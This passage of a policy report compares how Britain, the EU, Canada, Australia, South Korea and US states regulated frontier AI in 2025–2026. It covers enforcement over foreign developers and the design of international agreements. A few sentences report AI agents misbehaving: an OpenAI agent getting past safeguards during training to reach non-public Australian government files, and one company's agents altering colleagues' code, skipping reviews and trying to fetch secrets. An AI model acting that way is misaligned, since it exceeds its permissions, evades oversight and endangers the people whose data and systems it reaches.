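For the next year, ministers mostly declined to give reasons. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), which republishes the official record. When an MP asked about progress in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government did not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month a peer quoted Labour's manifesto and pointed out that the government had produced neither the promised consultation nor a draft in 18 months (Westminster Brief).

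In February 2026, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan how Britain managed risks while AI models were being designed and developed. He replied that the government could regulate better when it could identify a particular harm, and that existing laws, such as privacy laws, already applied to developers (UK Parliament).

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. When an MP asked where it was, a minister talked instead about the Opportunities Action Plan, three quarters of which the government said it had delivered. LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* reports that Jones, Starmer's chief secretary, said on television at around the same time that British law-making was too slow for AI, since the Online Safety Act had taken eight years. He also said that the EU tried to predict harms, regulated badly and stopped innovation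 "from happening at all". He wanted ministers to have powers in advance so that they could act faster, and was not arguing against legislation in general.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal content from AI chatbots. It also bans tools that create fake nude images of real people. Ministers extended British online safety law even though American officials had attacked it as a threat to free speech. Fear of Washington therefore did not stop Britain from regulating technology companies when the victims were easy to identify and the public was angry.

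In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker said that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning (Westminster Brief). Another speaker, from the party that had founded the AI Security Institute, accepted that Britain would never be the centre of AI, as the United States is. He still wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply a common set of principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

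On 16 July a minister set out the government's settled position in the Lords: "We will legislate where we need to." The debate is reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She argued that the best rules were specific to where people used AI, such as in schools or drug research. The bill she mentioned was meant to make regulation serve growth. The peer who had questioned her objected that the AI Security Institute had no power to compel companies to cooperate.

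As his objection shows, the government had given up its 2024 promise about what developers do before anyone uses their models. Rules for schools and hospitals don't cover that stage. By the summer of 2026 ministers were defending a different policy, and it had become misleading to call the bill "delayed".

Copyright was probably another obstacle to an AI bill. The government admitted in March 2026 that neither the creative industries nor technology companies supported its earlier plans for AI and copyright. The same dispute had already held up a data bill, which the two Houses of Parliament sent back and forth, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. An AI bill would have let Parliament reopen the argument. That would help explain why ministers avoided even a short bill, though this is conjecture about their motives.

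### Narayan's case against a bill

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at first, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

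At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal position, because a developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies material without permission risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its case after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place there. As the case illustrates, British copyright law does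 little about models trained abroad.

Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger. It implies that a British ban would be irrelevant, which may be true of a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. But Sobel's bill also covered deployment and operation, which need far fewer chips than training. The argument is even weaker against the bill Labour had promised, because Britain could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them to British customers.

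The government had not ruled out legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later the Foreign Office told the Lords that existing regulators would supervise most AI systems "at the point of use". Its answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described international work that was mainly shared research and testing.

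### International agreement first

British ministers were interested in international rules before Burnham took office. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Her assurance is modest but direct evidence that ministers considered how the US government would react even when they were planning only to cooperate on tests.

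In July the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, argued that the world should not wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima before agreeing rules, as it had with nuclear technology. She wanted Britain to build a consensus on safety standards with countries including China and the United States, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Hiroszima w świecie AI”. Dramatyczne ostrzeżenie ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

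Burnham said at the United Nations in September that elected governments, not technology companies, had to make the fundamental decisions about AI. His office said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. A testing law like the one Labour had promised could have made part of that expectation enforceable.

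Burnham's tone became much more urgent on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes part of the transcript. Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions.

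Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked Burnham about an AI bill, he did not promise one or give a timetable, and indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He accepted that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. He pointed to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, under which ministers could add some requirements, but acknowledged that it did not fully deal with AI.

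There is a reasonable case for agreeing on an international standard before passing a British law. One standard would be easier for developers to follow than many national ones, and a British law written now might conflict with whatever governments later agree. A shared rule would also do more about models that are never released in Britain. But Britain could still pass a basic testing duty now and amend it later, and the EU passed its own law without waiting for an international standard.

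Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's call for guardrails with Trump's claim that AI needs only a strong and smart president. A wish to please Trump is therefore a poor explanation of Burnham's position. Britain is also not indifferent to the dangers, since it gives its AI Security Institute about eight times as much money as the United States gives its equivalent.

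Fear of the companies also explains less than it did in 2025. Burnham told the committee that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed. They may have meant intervention by the American government, or a common rule that would also bind their competitors, so they might not welcome a British law.

The policy nevertheless gives the American government considerable influence over British law. If Britain waits for principles that the whole G20 can accept, any member can delay the process, and the United States opposed global controls that same autumn. Britain could pass a national bill without Trump's consent. Burnham may have chosen the international route because he thinks it will work better, but American objections could delay British rules as much as a policy of deference would.

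### The European Union

The EU had already passed its AI Act in 2024, so holding back its rules required changing the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported, six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to begin.

The table shows the Omnibus's effect on the main groups of duties.

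| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus gave companies that sell high-risk systems an extra 12 to 16 months to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent.

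The EU relaxed its timetable for thousands of businesses that sell or use AI, many of them European, but not for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most developers in this second group are American, though Epoch AI estimates that the French model Mistral Large 2 was trained with about twice the threshold number of operations.

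The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. These administrative problems would have existed even if every frontier developer had been European.

The political case came largely from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, he argued that Europe was falling behind the United States mainly because it had failed to produce large technology companies. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi blamed fragmented markets and scarce capital as well as regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators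 dealing with digital networks. A year later he called for pausing the AI Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer, which is close to what the Omnibus did.

American pressure came from the Trump administration, mainly in 2025. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Much of this pressure was about taxes, online platforms and competition law rather than AI safety.

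The Omnibus matches Draghi's argument more closely than it matches the American demands. The EU postponed the high-risk stage, which Draghi had singled out. Washington had objected to the code for general-purpose models, but the Commission published it in July 2025, and the duties for those models began on time the next month. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year pause that would have covered those duties too, but did not get it.

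American threats may have contributed to the delay. They gave the Commission another reason to look flexible, and American companies that sell high-risk systems also benefit. But Draghi published his report two months before Trump's election, and European businesses had been making similar complaints for years. The United States influenced Europe more by example, because its economy had produced the kind of companies Europe wanted.

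### Canada, Australia and South Korea

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed for domestic reasons. The government introduced the bill in 2022, with duties for "high-impact" systems. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament two weeks before Trump took office. The suspension killed every unfinished bill.

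The decision not to revive the bill was more closely connected to the United States. In June 2025 Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the country would stop "over-indexing" on warnings and regulation so that its economy could benefit from AI. He added that international restraint was difficult because the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. This reasoning is close to the undercutting argument. But Solomon also wanted economic growth, and he still planned to legislate on privacy and data.

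Canada also clearly yielded to American pressure on a different subject. At the end of that June, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. The effect of American pressure is easy to see when Washington names a particular measure and threatens a penalty for it. There is no comparable sequence of events for the Canadian AI bill.

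In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied on existing laws, which ministers said already applied to AI in most respects. The government's economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, had recommended pausing the guardrails because unnecessary rules could hold back productivity. These reasons are domestic, but they are similar to the arguments American officials make.

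Australia may have changed its position since then. In the British Lords debate of 16 July 2026, a peer who advises a law firm on AI regulation said Australia would adopt mandatory standards for AI. He asked whether Britain would follow, and the minister's answer did not mention Australia (Westminster Brief). A passing remark in another country's parliament is weak evidence of Australian policy, but if it is right, the retreat of December 2025 lasted only about seven months.

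South Korea legislated despite depending on the United States for its defence and having AI companies of its own that it wants to protect. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026, even though South Korea was negotiating over American tariffs during 2025. Under the Act, operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, businesses must label AI-generated content, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce safety risks.

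The Korean law is mild, so its passage is limited evidence about whether a stricter one could pass. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. Neither the US government nor the developers had much reason to fight it. But the promised British bill was also modest, and South Korea's experience suggests that a country in a similar position could have passed such a bill.

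### How far American dominance was the cause

Direct pressure from Washington explains little of the retreat. The Canadian bill lapsed before Trump took office, and Draghi's report and Britain's growth plan also came too early for him to have caused them. The EU kept its rules for frontier developers despite the American government's opposition. The best evidence for deference is the Guardian's February 2025 report about Britain, which relied on unnamed sources. Governments have reasons to hide deference, so they probably understate it in official statements.

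Governments cited economic growth in nearly all their official explanations for holding back safety rules. American dominance contributes to this concern, because countries without frontier developers hope to attract American investment and want their own companies to catch up. But American dominance does not determine how a government responds. Britain and the EU faced the same American companies and the same US president, yet made almost opposite choices. Britain abandoned its plan to regulate frontier developers but passed new laws against particular uses of AI. The EU postponed its rules on uses and kept its rules for frontier developers.

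The EU and Britain differed partly because the EU's rules were already law. Weakening them required the Commission, the Parliament and the member states to agree, while British ministers could drop their bill by not introducing it. The EU's market of about 450 million people also protects it better than Britain against companies withdrawing their models. American dominance made safety rules look riskier to both governments, but it had more effect in Britain, where the rules were still only a promise and the market was smaller.

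## Applying safety rules to developers in another country

The EU's rules for frontier developers apply mostly to American companies. The European Commission can set conditions for selling a model in the EU, but it cannot order a company in San Francisco to stop training one. Any country can set such conditions in its own market, though developers have fewer sales to lose in a small one.

### How the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers

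The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. A developer does this when it sells access to the model, offers the weights for download or builds the model into a chatbot that Europeans use.

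The EU AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, including one trained in Texas, but not to a model trained in the EU and sold only elsewhere. Under its preamble, developers selling in the EU should also follow EU copyright rules, wherever they trained the model. This goes further than British copyright law, which does little about training abroad. But it is legally less certain, because copyright normally applies country by country and a preamble does not bind companies as an article does.

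Suppose a Californian company wants to sell a new model in the EU. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The company must then meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions.

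If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may need to, because DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold but outscored Mistral Large 2, which is above it.

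Most large developers have agreed to meet the safety duties by following the Commission's code of practice. Signatories write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each systemic-risk model and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the first signatories was Chinese. The duties apply even to developers that don't sign the voluntary code, so Meta must show in some other way that it complies.

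The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to punish a developer for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before issuing an order, it may negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding.

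A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a young company can lose a much larger share of its turnover than Google can.

Before August 2026 the Commission mostly prepared for enforcement. It published the guidelines, the code and a template for describing training data, and told signatories that it would assume they were acting in good faith if they did not fully comply in the first year. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been slow to enforce other digital laws. It opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120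 million two years later. A lack of fines in the first months of the new powers would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission does not intend to use those powers.

### The Brussels effect

The EU can sometimes set standards for the rest of the world through the size of its market, an ability Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow the EU's rule everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several, or other governments may copy the rule. Bradford expects companies to apply a rule worldwide when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rule is strict, the customers it protects cannot move away and the company cannot cheaply make a separate version for Europe.

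Training is very expensive, so an AI developer has good reason to train one model for every market. If selling that model in Europe requires testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, customers in Brazil also get a model that has passed those tests. Release dates, features and terms of service are much easier to vary by country. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about training and testing than for rules about what users see. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that some, but not all, of the EU's AI rules would spread this way.

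In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. It also created a form for objecting to the use of personal data, but offered it only to Europeans. The Italian order probably led to the worldwide setting, although OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

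In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its new models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, does not allow people or companies based in the EU to use the model. Meta's main complaint was about data protection rather than AI safety, but the case shows that a large developer can restrict its models in Europe without changing what it offers elsewhere.

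Smith cites research by GovAI, which found that developers released 11 per cent of models later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU altogether. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can hardly explain delays there, and it may explain only part of the four-point difference between Britain and the EU. Developers released the other 89 per cent of models in the EU without such a delay, which suggests that they rarely find it worthwhile to avoid Europe. It does not suggest that the EU changed how they built the models.

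The evidence that the EU has changed what developers do in Europe is clearer than the evidence that it has changed their safety practices worldwide. Leading developers publish frameworks for managing dangerous abilities, which people in any country can read, and the EU's code of practice requires such frameworks. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and California now requires them too. The EU has made a voluntary practice mandatory, which would matter if a company wanted to drop it.

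Other governments have copied parts of the EU's approach. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it requires large foreign companies without an office there to appoint a local representative. Its fines are so small that foreign developers would lose little by ignoring it.

### Britain's clause of October 2026

Britain can already influence foreign developers through laws that do not mention AI. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain, it changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition authority, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). It also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator. Meta had reason to cooperate because it has many British users and both regulators can issue fines. But consumer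 and data protection law concerns how a company treats its users, and gives officials little say over whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

In August ministers proposed a stronger power over companies' access to the British market. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove its products. Ministers could keep the supplier's name secret. The proposal adapts the powers that Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei. Such an order is easy to enforce because it binds the customer, who is in Britain. It also deprives the customer of the product, which is a serious loss if that product is the best available model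 for finding flaws in the customer's own software.

These powers would do little to help the government find out what had gone wrong inside a foreign company. On 12 October, Narayan told the House of Commons that Britain could not "rely solely on" developers to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised to consider changes to the same bill and to set up a team for major incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plan contained "no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she warned that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and energy companies.

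A week later the government proposed a clause on AI. The clause is meant to let the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. The government also proposed that information be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

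There is dispute over how much power the clause gives ministers. Smith describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those who refuse. The connection to Britain would come through essential services, since a developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model. This would apply to an open-weight model too, even if its developer had no contract with the energy company.

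Miller gives a narrower account in *Cyber security*, writing that the government could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Officials would usually have to wait until something had gone wrong. Both accounts may be accurate, since a clause can give ministers wide powers of inspection but let them use those powers only after certain incidents. The difference matters to developers because a company that has had no incident could be inspected at any time under the power that worries Smith, but would have little to fear from the one Miller describes.

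The minister seemed unsure what the clause would cover. When Chi Onwurah asked him for an example in a Commons debate in late November, he said he might have to write to her. Miller also notes that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His company's agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident to report. Miller's company works on monitoring AI agents, which gives him an interest in stricter rules, but reports of near misses would give a regulator useful warning.

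Smith's concern about scrutiny is reasonable, because the government introduced a power over foreign developers late in the passage of a bill about something else. She expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. MPs debated it again a month later, but the minister could not give an example, so that debate offers little reassurance. Parliament will also have less control over the secondary legislation, which it can normally accept or reject but not amend.

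The government rejected a more drastic power, proposed by members of the House of Lords, that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is the irrelevance version of the undercutting argument. It is sound for a model running in Virginia, but a shutdown order could still stop an agent running in a British data centre.

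### Models that are not for sale

Rules that govern the sale of AI models are weakest before a model goes on sale. The AI Act's duties do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore have no duties to the Commission for its most capable model while using it to write software and design the next model. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the safety duties apply earlier, because the Commission's guidelines count the main training run as part of the model's lifecycle. But the Commission can enforce those duties only if it knows that the model exists, and the developer can later decide not to sell it.

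In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past its safeguards during training and reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The case became public about three months later, in September, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of wider compromise. Narayan repeated this assurance in a speech reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, and said it was likely, "if not inevitable", that someone would breach Britain's defences too.

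Australia had no AI law that gave OpenAI a deadline for reporting the incident. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that anything has happened. Australian prosecutors can pursue computer crimes committed from abroad, but they generally have to prove that somebody intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is difficult if an agent acted against its developer's wishes.

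The Australian parliament could do little about the incident afterwards. Its committees can summon witnesses who are in Australia, but they cannot in practice compel an executive in California to appear. An American company may send someone voluntarily to protect its reputation and its business with the government.

Parliament has more power over how future incidents are reported. It could make prompt reporting a condition of selling AI services in Australia, including for incidents that occur in training. OpenAI would then have to weigh the embarrassment of reporting an incident against the risk to its Australian revenue. Such a law would go further than the guardrails Australia dropped in 2025, but it would still depend on OpenAI noticing what its agent had done and reporting it honestly, because Australian officials cannot inspect a training run in the United States.

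### Withheld products, open weights and unpaid fines

A company that withholds a model from a market avoids the duties that come with selling it there, but a partial release may still trigger them. If an American developer gives a restricted model to a few chosen organisations and one is a European bank, it has probably placed the model on the EU market, because the AI Act does not require a public launch for a model to count as placed there. If all the organisations are outside Europe, the Commission has no right to test the model, even though a criminal who obtained it could attack a European bank.

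The AI Act excuses developers of open-weight models from some of the paperwork and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a systemic-risk model, but the developer can only take the file off its own website, and copies that others have downloaded remain available. A European company that heavily retrains an open-weight model may take on the developer's duties for its own version. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, which hardly any company would use.

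Italy's treatment of DeepSeek shows how far a regulator can control a foreign developer. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the company about its use of personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order achieved its aim of protecting people who would have typed personal information into the app. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them, so a similar order about dangerous abilities would have achieved very little.

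A fine has little effect if the regulator can't collect it. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total for breaking data protection law. Clearview has no office in the EU and has denied that the law applies to it, and the authorities have struggled to make it pay. The Commission would find it much easier to collect from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have European offices, staff and paying customers. A Chinese developer that gives away its weights and earns nothing in Europe would be nearly as hard to collect from as Clearview. The market rules therefore work best on American companies, which already follow many of the practices, and worst on the developers whose models most readily carried out cyberattack tasks in government tests.

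### Access by agreement

Britain has tried to learn about models before release by asking developers for access. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. Developers share their models with the institute voluntarily. Unlike a regulator that acts only after release, the institute can find flaws the developer missed in time for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

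In late summer 2026, Anthropic exposed the weakness of the arrangement by deciding not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release. Mondaq reported fears that this was part of a protectionist strategy to keep new models under American control. A single refusal does not establish such a strategy, since a company may also skip a test to save time. ITPro reported that by mid-October the institute had "once again" been given access to major American models. The loss and return of access within weeks suggests that Britain's arrangements work well when developers cooperate but leave the government no legal remedy if they refuse.

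Restricted models give the developer even more control. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, rather than putting it on general sale, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Governments wanted access to such a model both to test how dangerous it was and to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The second purpose makes a government a customer as well as a regulator. ITPro reported that Britain's pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems by October.

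The danger of being left out became more concrete later that month, when AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Governments and companies took sites offline on 22 October to repair them. Smith notes that the discovery was made with OpenAI's tools, and argues that Britain cannot risk rules that delay its access to new models. The example supports early access for defenders. It is weaker evidence against testing, because defenders can use a model under restricted access while officials decide whether to allow its public release.

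Access is likely to be unequal because it depends on each government's relationship with a few companies. Developers have a reason beyond goodwill to cooperate with Britain, because its institute's skilled evaluators test their models for free. Most countries have no such institute. At the end of November Andy Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also offered its expertise to other countries. A government without evaluators could learn a good deal about a model from Britain, but only if the developer had shown Britain the model, and only as much as their agreement allowed Britain to share.

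### American laws that matter abroad

Because most frontier developers are American, the laws that govern their conduct before release are mainly American. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by autumn 2026, but some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 is particularly important because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. The table compares it with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models.

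| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
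| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American fines are very small for companies of this size. But California can enforce its law against a company's headquarters and staff, and SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their models, which the EU's rules on selling largely miss. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It therefore gives some protection to people in other countries, who had no part in making it.

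SB 53 protects people in other countries only incidentally. Developers send their incident reports to California officials, who have no duty to warn the Australian government. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The intrusion into the Australian portal injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent's behaviour counted as deception under the law.

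Other state laws matter much less to foreigners. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. The law protects people who work in Illinois. If a French company uses the same software to reject a French applicant, the applicant has to rely on French and EU law. American law substitutes for other countries' rules only where it governs how developers build and test their models, because foreigners use the same models.

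Foreign governments also have no say in whether these laws last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court struck down SB 53, or Congress replaced it with something weaker, Californians and people in other countries would both lose its protections. European officials could still demand documents and tests under their own law, which is a reason for the EU to keep duties that overlap with California's.

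## Agreements between countries

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer, and cannot rely on the developer's home country to do so, can still try to agree on rules with that country. Politicians mostly use the undercutting argument against safety rules, but it is also a reason to seek such agreements. If an American halt would achieve little because Chinese developers would carry on, a halt that included China would avoid that problem. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who has led talks with China on AI, has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Anyone who believes that has good reason to oppose slowing down alone but to want a deal under which China slows down too.

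The argument supports joint limits only in some cases. A government confident of winning a race may prefer it to mutual restraint, and one that distrusts its rival may doubt that any deal would hold. A country can address harms that stay within its borders without an agreement.

### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if others accept it too. The United States could promise, for example, not to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power as long as China did the same. Neither country would have to go first, and each could withdraw if the other cheated.

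If a country offers to limit its AI development on the condition that others do the same, the limit has to be measurable. Before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Anyone could check the percentages, but whether other countries' efforts were "comparable" was a matter of opinion, and the EU kept the lower target. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" if China does would have the same weakness.

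Each country also needs a way to catch cheating in time. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier two-country example are monthly: 3 for each country while both are careful, 4 for a country that races in secret, and 1 for each once the other finds out and races too. If the agreement has *T* months to run, a country that keeps its word gets 3*T*. A country that cheats for *d* months before it is caught gets 4*d* + (*T* − *d*), or *T* + 3*d*. A country therefore gains by cheating only if it stays undetected for more than two-thirds of the agreement's remaining term. Inspectors would have eight months to catch a cheat in a one-year agreement, but only two in a three-month one. They would have less time if a secret head start could decide the race.

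Finally, breaking the agreement must have consequences. At a minimum, the other side stops holding back, but countries can add further penalties. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to outsiders. The protocol could also take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined.

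### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest things to check. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would need about 145,000 of them for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 200 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines of such a site, and Epoch AI already uses similar images to estimate data centres' capacity. But an image cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer might split a run between several smaller sites.

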